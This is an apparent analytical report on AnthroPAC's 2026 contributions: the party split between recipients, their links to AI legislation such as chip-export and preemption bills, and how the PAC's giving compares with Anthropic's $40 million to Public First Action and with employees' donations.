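| House Conservatives Fund | The Republican Study Committee |

The House Conservatives Fund is the PAC of the largest conservative caucus in the House. Legis1 reports that Pfluger, the Texas congressman elected to lead the caucus in November 2024, planned to expand the PAC's electoral work, hire a full-time political director and support vulnerable incumbents. AnthroPAC also gave $2,500 to Pfluger's own campaign, bringing its total for the two committees to $7,500. Risch's total was the same, but the two committees linked to Pfluger have separate contribution limits.

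The five-to-one ratio may reflect how the parties are organized more than a partisan preference. House Democrats have several large caucuses with well-known PACs that regularly ask companies for money. Republicans have fewer, and Republican members raise more of this kind of money through their own PACs. The rest of AnthroPAC's giving fits that explanation.

### Leadership PACs

The remaining $33,500 went to ten committees that mostly appear to belong to individual politicians. Only two can be confidently tied to a sponsor. In The Arena PAC, Hill's leadership PAC, received $1,500. Hill chairs the House Financial Services Committee, according to Legis1. The Laurel Lee Victory Fund, named for a Florida Republican congresswoman, received $3,500. "Victory fund" is the usual name for a joint fundraising committee, which divides each gift among several participants, so part of the $3,500 may have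 gone to Lee's campaign and part to other Republican committees.

The names of three others are strong hints:

| PAC | Amount | Likely sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Fongress PAC | $7,000 in two payments | Vince Fong, a California Republican |
| Wild and Wonderful PAC | $3,500 | Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican |
| Alabama First PAC | $3,500 | An Alabama politician, probably Republican |

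"Wild and wonderful" is West Virginia's slogan, and the state's members of Congress are all Republicans, so that entry is probably Republican, though its sponsor is uncertain. The party of the Alabama entry is less certain because that state also has Democrats in the House.

The remaining $14,500 went to five PACs whose names don't indicate a party: American Security PAC ($4,000), Americans Making Opportunities PAC ($3,500), Spike PAC ($3,500), Expect More Leadership PAC ($2,500) and Winning for America PAC ($1,000). A leadership PAC must identify its sponsor when it registers with the FEC, so this money could be assigned by party after checking the five registration forms.

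Legis1 cites Issue One, a nonpartisan reform group that sees leadership PACs as a way to evade contribution limits and buy access. The concern about limits is that a donor who has given the maximum to a politician's campaign can give again through that politician's leadership PAC. AnthroPAC doesn't seem to have done this with the sponsors who can be named. Hill, Lee, Fong and Capito aren't on its candidate list, so it gave to their PACs or joint funds instead of their campaigns.

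The complaint about access is harder to dismiss. Money given to a leadership PAC mostly passes to other politicians, and the sponsor gets the credit for handing it out. Hill's In The Arena PAC spent $1.43 million through July, of which $1.17 million went to other Republican candidates and committees. AnthroPAC's $1,500 arrived on September 30, too late to be in those figures, but it presumably went the same way. A donor that wanted to help particular candidates could give to them directly, so the contribution makes more sense as a gift to Hill that also helps Republicans whom AnthroPAC did not choose.

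### The combined split

Adding everything together puts the Democrats slightly ahead before the uncertain PACs are assigned:

| | Democratic | Republican | Party unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | $94,250 | $104,000 | $0 |
| Party committees | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Caucus and similar PACs | $25,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Leadership PACs and the Lee fund | $0 | $5,000 | $28,500 |
| **Total** | **$149,250** | **$144,000** | **$28,500** |

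The Republican share would be 44.8 percent if all $28,500 went to Democrats and 53.6 percent if it all went to Republicans. Counting the Fongress, Wild and Wonderful and Alabama First PACs as Republican raises the low end to 49.1 percent, and the most likely result is a small Republican lead.

Removing one of the two Fongress payments, in case it is a duplicate, would move these figures by less than one percentage point.

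### What an even split can show

Press reports in April said AnthroPAC would give to both parties, which some Trump-aligned figures doubted. It clearly did, and neither party received only token gifts. The median contribution was the same for each party, and AnthroPAC funded leaders of both and gave equal amounts to their campaign committees. Any plausible correction to the data would still show giving to both parties.

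These totals are much weaker evidence about why AnthroPAC gave, because three different approaches could have produced them. AnthroPAC might have looked for people who work on AI and found them in both parties. It might have funded whoever held useful positions. Or it might have decided on an even split in advance, to protect the company from looking partisan, and then chosen recipients to fit.

The choice of recipients suggests that AnthroPAC gave to people because of their positions in Congress. It funded chairs and their Democratic counterparts, gave the largest amounts to House Democrats in the leadership, and preferred senators with years left in their terms to those in difficult races. But people in useful positions often write AI bills, so the same choices could also reflect an interest in AI policy. The near-total absence of newcomers counts somewhat against that second explanation,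 since a PAC looking for commitment to AI policy would probably have found at least one promising candidate outside Congress.

Some evidence also supports a target. Contributions to House and Senate candidates leaned toward opposite parties and nearly balanced out, and the smallest contributions differed in size between the parties. Neither pattern is conclusive, because with 81 recipients and only seven different amounts, some patterns will appear by chance.

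Party labels also don't show disagreements within each party. A donor could fund 43 Republicans and 38 Democrats who all held the same view of how to regulate AI, or who were deeply divided on it, and the party split would be the same.

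## Whether the recipients work on AI policy, and on which side

About 59 of the 81 candidates AnthroPAC funded led a party in Congress or sat on a committee that handles AI, chips or defense. A little over half of Congress also fits that description, which weakens the figure as evidence of close targeting. At least 21 recipients have sponsored AI legislation, and ten of those backed measures that clearly match what Anthropic asks for. One recipient, Representative Michael Baumgartner, introduced a bill that clearly conflicts with it.

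### What Anthropic asks of Congress

In a February post announcing a donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, Anthropic (2026) listed its priorities as more public disclosure by developers about their models, a strong federal framework for AI, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposed any federal law that would override state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

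Anthropic (2026) turned much of this into detailed proposals in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The rules would cover developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model and, every six months, a wider risk report reviewed by an independent evaluator. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the government.

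The framework is less definite about how to stop a dangerous model. It offers several options, including fines and a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes a violation, and suggests the agency in charge might have to go to court first. Under the framework, Congress should preempt state law only if the federal rules match or exceed the framework's strongest measures, and only for the functions those rules cover.

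A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the fall is hard to reconcile with that condition. Politico published the leaked text on October 16. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

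Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the draft bill would override state laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Anthropic had advocated for all three, according to its *Policy* page. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, although the June framework had warned that companies might shop around for lenient ones. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said after the leak that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

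Anthropic had two positions on preemption in 2026, and some recipients score differently depending on which one is used. The comparisons below use the June framework because Anthropic published it as its own view, with notes where using the October draft would change the result.

Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying from January to March. The subjects it listed were export controls, AI standards, energy, health care, children's online safety and the Defense Department's rules for using AI. One of the few bills it named was the AI OVERWATCH Act, on chip exports. Lobbyists have to disclose subjects but don't have to disclose positions, so evidence that Anthropic supports a bill has to come from its other publications. Its position on chips is fairly clear, since it calls on its policy page for strict controls on advanced chips and the equipment used to make them.

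### Leadership posts and committee seats

Several congressional committees have jurisdiction over parts of this agenda. House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce handle most technology bills. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking oversee export controls. House Science covers federal AI research and standards, and the Armed Services and Intelligence committees cover military and intelligence uses of AI.

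This table counts each person once, even if they sit on several of these committees. "Party leaders" means floor leaders, whips and the chairs of each party's caucus or conference.

| Post | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | Aguilar, Clark, Emmer, McClain, Schumer | $15,000 |
| House Energy and Commerce | Balderson, Bilirakis, Carter, Fry, Guthrie, Houchin, Hudson, Menendez, Mullin, Obernolte, Pallone, Pfluger, Ruiz | $32,250 |
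| House Armed Services | Davis, Gooden, Harrigan, Rogers, Smith, Tran, Vasquez, Wittman | $15,500 |
| House Foreign Affairs | Baumgartner, Bera, Huizenga, Lieu, Mast, Meeks | $15,000 |
| House Science | Franklin, Lofgren | $4,500 |
| House Intelligence | Crawford, Himes, LaHood | $4,500 |
| Senate Commerce | Blunt Rochester, Budd, Cantwell, Luján, Moreno, Schatz, Sheehy | $23,500 |
| Senate Banking | Banks, Cramer, Hagerty, McCormick, Ricketts, Rounds, Warnock | $13,500 |
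| Senate Armed Services | Blumenthal, Kelly, Reed, Rick Scott | $13,000 |
| Senate Intelligence | Cotton, Heinrich, Risch, Warner | $16,000 |
| **Total** | **59 recipients** | **$152,750** |

These 59 people make up 73 percent of the candidates and received 77 percent of the money. The count is based on committee assignments from early in the Congress that began in January 2025, and on the assumption that Mike Rogers is the Alabama congressman. Members can change committees, so a count based on the official 2026 lists could differ by a few people.

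The result means little for the Senate, because each senator sits on several committees and about seven in ten would pass the test. Of the 29 senators AnthroPAC funded, 23 pass, while 29 senators chosen at random would include about 20 or 21 who do.

In the House, a little under half of all members would pass, while 36 of AnthroPAC's 52 recipients did, about 11 more than expected by chance. Much of the difference comes from members of the Energy and Commerce Committee, who make up about an eighth of the House but a quarter of AnthroPAC's House recipients. The committee's work has obvious relevance to an AI company, but it also covers health care, energy and telecoms. Its members are therefore popular with corporate PACs of every kind, and an insurer's PAC might also give to a disproportionate number of them.

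The test also misses people who work on AI policy. Senator Adam Schiff, who wrote one of the strictest AI bills in Congress, sits on none of these committees. Neither does Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who got $2,500. Moran wrote an op-ed urging his party to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists the op-ed in a roundup. Adding the Appropriations committees would bring in Patty Murray, Chris Coons and several others, but it would also raise the share of Congress that passes the test.

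### AI bills

Votes would be better evidence than committee seats, but Congress has held few useful ones. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The best-known Senate vote on AI doesn't show which side the recipients are on either. In 2025, Republicans tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from regulating AI, and senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, as Andrews reported for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Only Thom Tillis, who isn't on AnthroPAC's list, voted against removal. Every senator AnthroPAC later funded therefore voted the way Anthropic would have wanted, but so did Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the provision. By then a compromise had collapsed and the provision was certain to fail.

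At least 21 recipients introduced AI legislation or took part in its launch in 2025 or 2026. Together they received $56,500, or 28 percent of the money given to candidates. The table lists one measure or group of measures for each recipient, although some have several.

| Subject | Recipients | Total | Compared with Anthropic's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Banks, Coons, Cotton, Huizenga, Mast, Ricketts | $15,500 | Agrees |
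| Government evaluation of AI, or protection for AI whistleblowers | Blumenthal, Lieu, Schatz | $10,500 | Agrees |
| Removing the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws | Cantwell | $3,500 | Agrees |
| FRONTIER Act | Franklin, Houchin, Obernolte | $7,000 | Partly agrees |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | $3,500 | Partly agrees |
| Overriding state AI laws | Baumgartner | $1,500 | Conflicts |
| Other AI subjects | Heinrich, Husted, Nunn, Rounds, Rick Scott, Warner | $15,000 | No clear position |

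The count of 21 is a minimum because the table leaves out most members who only cosponsored a colleague's bill. Including them would make the test too easy to pass. The law firm Steptoe's table of federal AI legislation (2026) lists bills as narrow as one requiring federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications. Cosponsoring that bill is almost no evidence of a member's view on the issues Anthropic lobbies on.

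The "other" row has the same problem. Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds introduced a bill to let financial firms test AI products under looser rules, and Jon Husted wrote one on children's use of AI companions. Mark Warner's bill would require employers to report job losses caused by AI. Anthropic has published ideas on children and jobs, but they aren't specific enough to show that it supports these bills.

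Two politicians linked to PACs that AnthroPAC funded have also worked on AI bills. French Hill, whose leadership PAC received $1,500, led the House version of the bill on AI in finance. Shelley Moore Capito, the likely sponsor of Wild and Wonderful PAC, joined the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill against AI scams.

### Where the bills and Anthropic agree

#### Chip exports

The clearest agreement is on chips, and five of the six recipients in that row are Republicans. Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include a way to check their location, so that officials could catch smuggling. Bill Huizenga introduced the House version. Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers serve American buyers before selling scarce advanced chips to China. Pete Ricketts and Coons proposed to stop the Commerce Department, for two and a half years, from loosening its limits on chip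 sales.

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Anthropic named in its lobbying report. The bill would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. Mast has remained firm on the issue since, and at a hearing in early December he accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "very willful blindness" about chips diverted to China, as Hashim and colleagues reported.

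These bills fit Anthropic's stated concern about authoritarian governments, but they would also help its business. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need the same chips, and it would benefit from a rule putting American buyers first because it buys so much computing power. Either motive would explain giving the $15,500 to these six people, so the contributions don't show which mattered more.

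#### State laws

Anthropic's position is hardest to determine on preemption, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who received $3,500, best illustrates the difficulty.

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On July 23 they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Much of this resembles Anthropic's framework.

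FRONTIER would also set a single national standard. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models, but mostly leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Anthropic's June condition allows this only if FRONTIER is as strong as the framework's strongest measures. It is arguably close, because it sets standards for evaluators and gives the government a way to suspend a dangerous model. Obernolte's position is consistent with Anthropic's October draft. Hashim found that the draft and FRONTIER treat state laws in much the same way, except that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

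AnthroPAC gave $1,500 to Baumgartner, a Washington Republican. His American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, introduced in September 2025, would temporarily stop states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI models and systems. The bill has no safety requirements like those Anthropic wants Congress to pass first, so it conflicts with the June framework and goes well beyond the October draft. Baumgartner sits on the Foreign Affairs Committee, so the contribution may have had more to do with chips than with state laws.

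Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who received $3,500, was on the other side of that argument. When the compromise on the 2025 moratorium fell apart, Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn turned to her to co-sponsor a measure removing the whole provision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*.

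Rounds falls somewhere between them. During the 2025 fight, he told Axios that AI would need "a consistent policy throughout the United States" in the long term, but that states were acting because Congress was so slow (*Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*, 2025). Neither remark conflicts with Anthropic's position, which also accepts a national standard once it is strong enough.

#### Testing and blocking models

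Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, worked with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create an Energy Department program to evaluate advanced AI and inform federal oversight. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", quoted in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). Anthropic differs from the bill mainly on which agency should do this work. It has usually argued for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, but its framework also says that a government agency should ideally be able to evaluate models itself.

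Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, joined Obernolte on a House bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks, and Brian Schatz backed the Senate version. Anthropic asks for the same kind of protection in its framework. Lieu and Obernolte, who each got $3,500, had also led the House's bipartisan task force on AI in 2024, so they would be near the top of a list of House members who work on AI, whatever their views.

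Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further than Anthropic's proposals because it would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as Hashim and colleagues explain. Under the options in Anthropic's June framework, a company could release a model without approval, and an agency could act if the company had skipped a required evaluation or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The October draft would make the government's job harder still, because a court would decide the question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. But MONITOR is consistent with Anthropic's preference for outside evaluators, and it would leave stronger state laws in place, which fits the June position on preemption.

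AnthroPAC gave Schiff $3,500 before he introduced the bill around the start of December, so the contribution can't have been a response to it. He also represents Anthropic's home state, which would be reason enough for a company PAC to give.

#### The party pattern

Five Republicans and five Democrats sponsored measures that clearly match Anthropic's positions. All five Republicans are counted because of measures on chips, and every Democrat except Coons because of measures on AI safety or state laws. A PAC could therefore put together a bipartisan list of people who agree with Anthropic on at least one issue, even if few people in either party agree with it on all of them.

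### AI legislators who are not on the list

The most important campaigns that AnthroPAC did not give to were those of three senators working on an AI safety bill in September, Klobuchar, Cruz and the Republican leader John Thune. Sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

A dispute with Anthropic may be part of the reason. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with the company had put the senators' agreement on hold. The report rests on unnamed sources and dates from around late October, after AnthroPAC had made most of its known gifts. Klobuchar's case has a simpler explanation, because she was running for governor of Minnesota and had no federal race of her own that year.

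AnthroPAC gave nothing to Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce, which Axios described as having key jurisdiction over AI. He isn't up for reelection until 2030, but AnthroPAC funded 18 other senators who weren't on the ballot. His support for the moratorium doesn't easily explain the omission either, because AnthroPAC gave $3,500 to Brett Guthrie, who chairs House Energy and Commerce, the committee that produced the House version.

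AnthroPAC also made no campaign contributions to four Republicans who had fought Cruz. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the moratorium's most ardent opponents. Their absence could be chance, since AnthroPAC funded about a quarter of Republican senators and four chosen at random would all be missing nearly a third of the time. Still, a PAC that cared most about protecting state AI laws would probably have started with these four.

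AnthroPAC funded all three of the FRONTIER Act's original Republican sponsors in the House (Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin) and none of its three original Democratic sponsors (Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam). Trahan has since introduced a revised version that doesn't override stronger state laws, which makes it closer than Obernolte's bill to the position on state laws that Anthropic published in June. Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the revised version, but Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking.

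Several leaders on chip exports are also missing from the candidate list. Elizabeth Warren worked with Banks on the GAIN AI Act, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, helped launch the House version of the Chip Security Act. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House's select committee on China.

AnthroPAC could have supported some of the politicians missing from its list by giving to their leadership PACs. The list doesn't include Cruz's Jobs, Freedom and Security PAC or Hawley's Fighting for Missouri PAC, but the five PACs with unidentified sponsors could still belong to Trahan or one of the others.

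Some members of Congress refuse money from corporate PACs, and FEC filings don't show offers that a candidate turned down. A candidate's absence from AnthroPAC's filings therefore can't prove that the PAC decided against giving to them. Absences are most useful as evidence when several candidates with something in common are all missing.

### Money for influence or money for agreement

The April press reports could mean that AnthroPAC would fund people who influence AI policy, whatever their views, or only those who agree with Anthropic about it.

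The first evidence that AnthroPAC chose recipients who agree with Anthropic is that ten of them have measures that match the company's positions, while only one, Baumgartner, has a bill that conflicts with them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because much of Anthropic's agenda is popular in Congress. Tight chip controls have support in both parties, and few members have sponsored or cosponsored a bill to override state AI laws without strong federal rules. A PAC that ignored members' opinions could easily have ended up with ten recipients like Cotton and Blumenthal and one like Baumgartner.

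Recipients who agree with Anthropic didn't get much larger gifts either. The 21 sponsors received an average of $2,690 each, compared with about $2,360 for the other recipients. Seventeen of the 25 people who got exactly $3,500 aren't sponsors. They include party leaders such as Chuck Schumer and Tom Emmer, along with Guthrie and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on Senate Armed Services.

Influence better explains those names and the tilt toward Energy and Commerce. It explains Franklin and Houchin less well, since neither is a party leader or a committee chair. AnthroPAC funded only about one in eight House Republicans, so if it had chosen at random, it would have had about a one in 400 chance of picking all three Republican sponsors of FRONTIER. The result is less surprising than that figure suggests, because two of the three sit on Energy and Commerce and it's easy to find a striking coincidence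 among 81 names. But the list also includes Cotton, Banks, Huizenga, Mast and Ricketts, so AnthroPAC does seem to have sought out Republicans who work on AI and chips.

There is less sign of this among the Democrats. Schiff, Blumenthal and Lieu have done serious work on AI, but AnthroPAC skipped all the Democrats who introduced FRONTIER and gave to several with no clear connection to AI. Many of its Democratic recipients hold leadership posts or senior committee seats, or are from California. AnthroPAC may have been more selective about Republicans because Anthropic already had support among Democrats and needed to build it among Republicans during a dispute with a Republican administration. That is speculation, since the filings don't show why AnthroPAC chose its recipients.

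Personal connections may explain a few of the other contributions. Anthropic's lobbying report for early 2026 lists its lobbyists' earlier government jobs. Benjamin Merkel was legislative director for Senator Murray until 2024, and Justin Maturo appears to have been deputy chief of staff to Representative Derek Tran until January 2026. AnthroPAC gave $3,500 to Murray and $1,500 to Tran, neither of whom is among the 21 sponsors of AI bills.

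## How AnthroPAC's giving differs from other money linked to Anthropic

AnthroPAC is the smallest of three sources of political money linked to Anthropic, and the only one that split its gifts to candidates about evenly between the parties. The company gave $40 million, about 200 times what AnthroPAC gave candidates, to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Anthropic employees, acting as individuals, gave about $4.9 million to campaigns and super PACs that Transformer tracks, nearly all of it in support of Democrats.

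| Whose money | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Employees', given individually | Four super PACs | $4.15 million |
| Employees', given individually | Seven candidates' campaigns | $780,162 |
| Employees', pooled in AnthroPAC | 81 candidates and 20 other committees | $321,750 |

The employee figures come from a mid-October copy of Transformer's page. Federal law bars a company with federal contracts from making political contributions, but allows its employees and its PAC to make them.

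### The company's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Most reporters assumed the money would pay for election ads, until Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had ruled this out. Neither the company nor the nonprofit had previously mentioned the restriction. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on contributions by government contractors.

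Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million on July 21, this time stating explicitly that neither gift could go toward helping or hurting anyone's campaign at any level of government.

The restriction probably still allows Anthropic's money to pay for ads that praise a politician without telling anyone how to vote. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt group that may run such ads and may also do some election work as long as that isn't its main activity. One of its ads said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urged viewers to call him about AI safeguards.

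Public First Action also funds super PACs that openly support candidates. By September 30 it had given about $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had given only the first $20 million. That leaves $60 million from other donors, so the group could have funded both super PACs without using Anthropic's money.

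Anthropic had supplied a quarter of the $80 million, which also casts doubt on the description of the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic" in Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page from a campaign finance tracker. The mistake is understandable, because in April the company was the only donor the group had disclosed, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

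Still, a restricted gift can help with elections indirectly. If Anthropic pays for a group's polling, staff and issue ads, the group can send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs. Anthropic's gifts probably increased what the network could spend on candidates, but nobody outside Public First Action can say by how much.

### Whom Public First Action's network supported

The two super PACs had spent $26.4 million on federal races by December 1, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group that supports AI regulation* (2026) said these committees had "donated to" candidates, but as super PACs they could only buy ads independently of the campaigns.

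This table compares their spending in support of candidates with AnthroPAC's gifts to the same people:

| Candidate | Party | Super PAC support | From AnthroPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Democratic | $15.03 million | None |
| Valerie Foushee | Democratic | $1.62 million | None |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | $1.49 million | None |
| Celeste Maloy | Republican | $998,739 | None |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | $959,908 | None |
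| Alexandra Mealer | Republican | $904,612 | None |
| Scott Singer | Republican | $857,426 | None |
| Kevin Hern | Republican | $808,341 | $1,000 |
| John Cowan | Republican | $758,576 | None |
| Brian Poindexter | Democratic | $570,204 | None |
| Colin Allred | Democratic | $399,676 | None |
| Bob Brooks | Democratic | $263,250 | None |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | $262,625 | $2,000 |

AnthroPAC funded only two of the 13 candidates, mostly because it gave almost exclusively to sitting members of Congress and nine of the 13 were from outside Congress. It funded two of the four who were already members.

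About 68 percent of the super PACs' money supported Democrats, 27 percent supported Republicans, and the rest paid for ads against three Republicans. The Democratic tilt comes from a single race, because 57 percent of the total went to supporting Bores, a New York state legislator. Among the other candidates they supported, Republicans got 71 percent of the money.

Public First Action also advertised under its own name. In July it announced a $15 million project to support Republicans, starting with more than $7 million in ads. The ads featured Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). AnthroPAC gave $2,500 to Cotton and $2,000 to Moody. Hawley and Donalds are not on its list of recipients.

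Donalds's main campaign that year was for governor of Florida, not for federal office. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that a PAC supporting him had also received money from Leading the Future, a super PAC on the other side of the AI dispute, which favors lighter regulation. Hawley's absence is harder to explain, since AnthroPAC funded many other senators who weren't up for election.

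The project was to support about a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter control of semiconductors or had worked to keep preemption of state AI laws out of the annual defense bill. Several Republicans on AnthroPAC's list, including Jim Banks, Bill Huizenga and Brian Mast, would also meet the semiconductor criterion. The two groups may therefore have agreed about who was worth supporting more often than the four names suggest.

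One of Public First Action's first ad campaigns, in February, supported Senator Marsha Blackburn, according to The Spokesman-Review. She was running for governor of Tennessee, a state office, which would explain why she isn't on AnthroPAC's list of federal candidates.

### Employees' gifts to campaigns

Anthropic employees gave directly to seven campaigns on Transformer's page, all of them Democratic:

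| Candidate | Running for | Employees' gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | House, New York | $263,000 |
| Scott Wiener | House, California | $202,199 |
| Manny Rutinel | House, Colorado | $191,863 |
| Mallory McMorrow | Senate, Michigan | $63,000 |
| Abdul El-Sayed | Senate, Michigan | $28,600 |
| Valerie Foushee | House, North Carolina | $17,500 |
| Colin Allred | House, Texas | $14,000 |

The total is almost four times what AnthroPAC gave its 81 candidates combined. AnthroPAC gave nothing to any of the seven. Only Foushee was in Congress, so AnthroPAC's preference for sitting members again explains much of the difference.

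The employees seem to have cared more about AI policy than about who already held office. Bores was the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener led the effort to pass California's SB 53. Both state laws require AI developers to be more open about safety. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analyzed gifts made through March and found that the median employee who donated to campaigns gave $6,500 in total. An individual or a new PAC may give a candidate at most $7,000 across a primary and a general election, so many of these donors were at or near the limit.

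An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that employees "make their own political donations as private citizens". Donations by employees of OpenAI, a rival company, support this. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that by the end of June, 45 Anthropic employees had given to Bores and 16 OpenAI employees had given him $86,000. The OpenAI employees gave even though their company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given millions to Leading the Future, whose network was spending to defeat Bores.

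Of the 51 donors who had given AnthroPAC the $5,000 maximum, 26 had also given to at least one of the seven Democrats. Their contributions to AnthroPAC helped fund 43 Republicans. Whoever runs the PAC therefore chose the balance between the parties, and it doesn't reflect how the PAC's biggest donors give when they pick the candidates themselves.

#### What the tracker leaves out

Transformer's page covers only part of the political giving by Anthropic's staff because it tracks a selected group of campaigns and committees connected with AI. An employee's gift to an ordinary Republican congressman or to the Democratic National Committee would not appear. The page also leaves out state elections. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, reported gifts to candidates and committees in that state while lawmakers were considering new AI safety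 rules.

The selection doesn't fully explain why all seven campaigns are Democratic, because the tracker also follows some Republicans. Its page for another company's employees lists $18,500 for Ricketts and $250 for Laurie Buckhout, while the Anthropic page lists nothing for either. Donations from Anthropic's employees probably went heavily to Democrats, but the exact share is unknown.

### Dario Amodei's $1 million and the Bores race

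The largest personal gifts went to super PACs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million in May to Public First, the third super PAC linked to Public First Action. Five other employees added about $2.15 million in June: Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000), Jan Leike ($400,000), Nicholas Joseph ($250,000) and Adam Jermyn ($5,000).

Amodei's gift is easy to confuse with the company's because the nonprofit and the super PAC have similar names. Anthropic gave to the nonprofit and barred it from using the money in elections. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) pointed out that Amodei gave his own money to the super PAC, which could spend it for or against candidates.

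Public First raised about $3.4 million that quarter and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its Democratic arm, although it describes itself as bipartisan. Most of that PAC's spending supported Bores, so most of Amodei's $1 million probably did too. Leike had also given $100,000 each to the Democratic and Republican super PACs, making him one of the few employees on the page with a large gift to a Republican group.

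Another employee, the machine learning researcher Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a separate super PAC supporting Bores. That is almost four times what AnthroPAC gave to candidates.

Bores lost the June 23 Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's network had spent about $6 million against Bores, according to Mission Local, less than half of the $15 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent for him.

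AI may not have mattered enough to voters. Fortune (2026) cited a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other. But a single primary is poor evidence of what the money achieved, since Bores might have lost by more without it.

The race also makes it harder to measure partisanship by counting dollars. The money for Bores supported a Democrat against other Democrats in a heavily Democratic district, so it could not have cost Republicans a seat. Rutinel, by contrast, was running for a seat held by a Republican, Gabe Evans, and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $599,445 opposing Evans. In Michigan, employees gave to both McMorrow and El-Sayed, who were competing for the same Democratic nomination. Leike, Ziegler and William Saunders each gave $7,000 to both.

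### Tom Brown's gifts to Republicans

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026). That is more than AnthroPAC gave to all its candidates in both parties combined. The donation doesn't appear on the Anthropic employees page of Transformer's tracker, so the tracker can miss large contributions.

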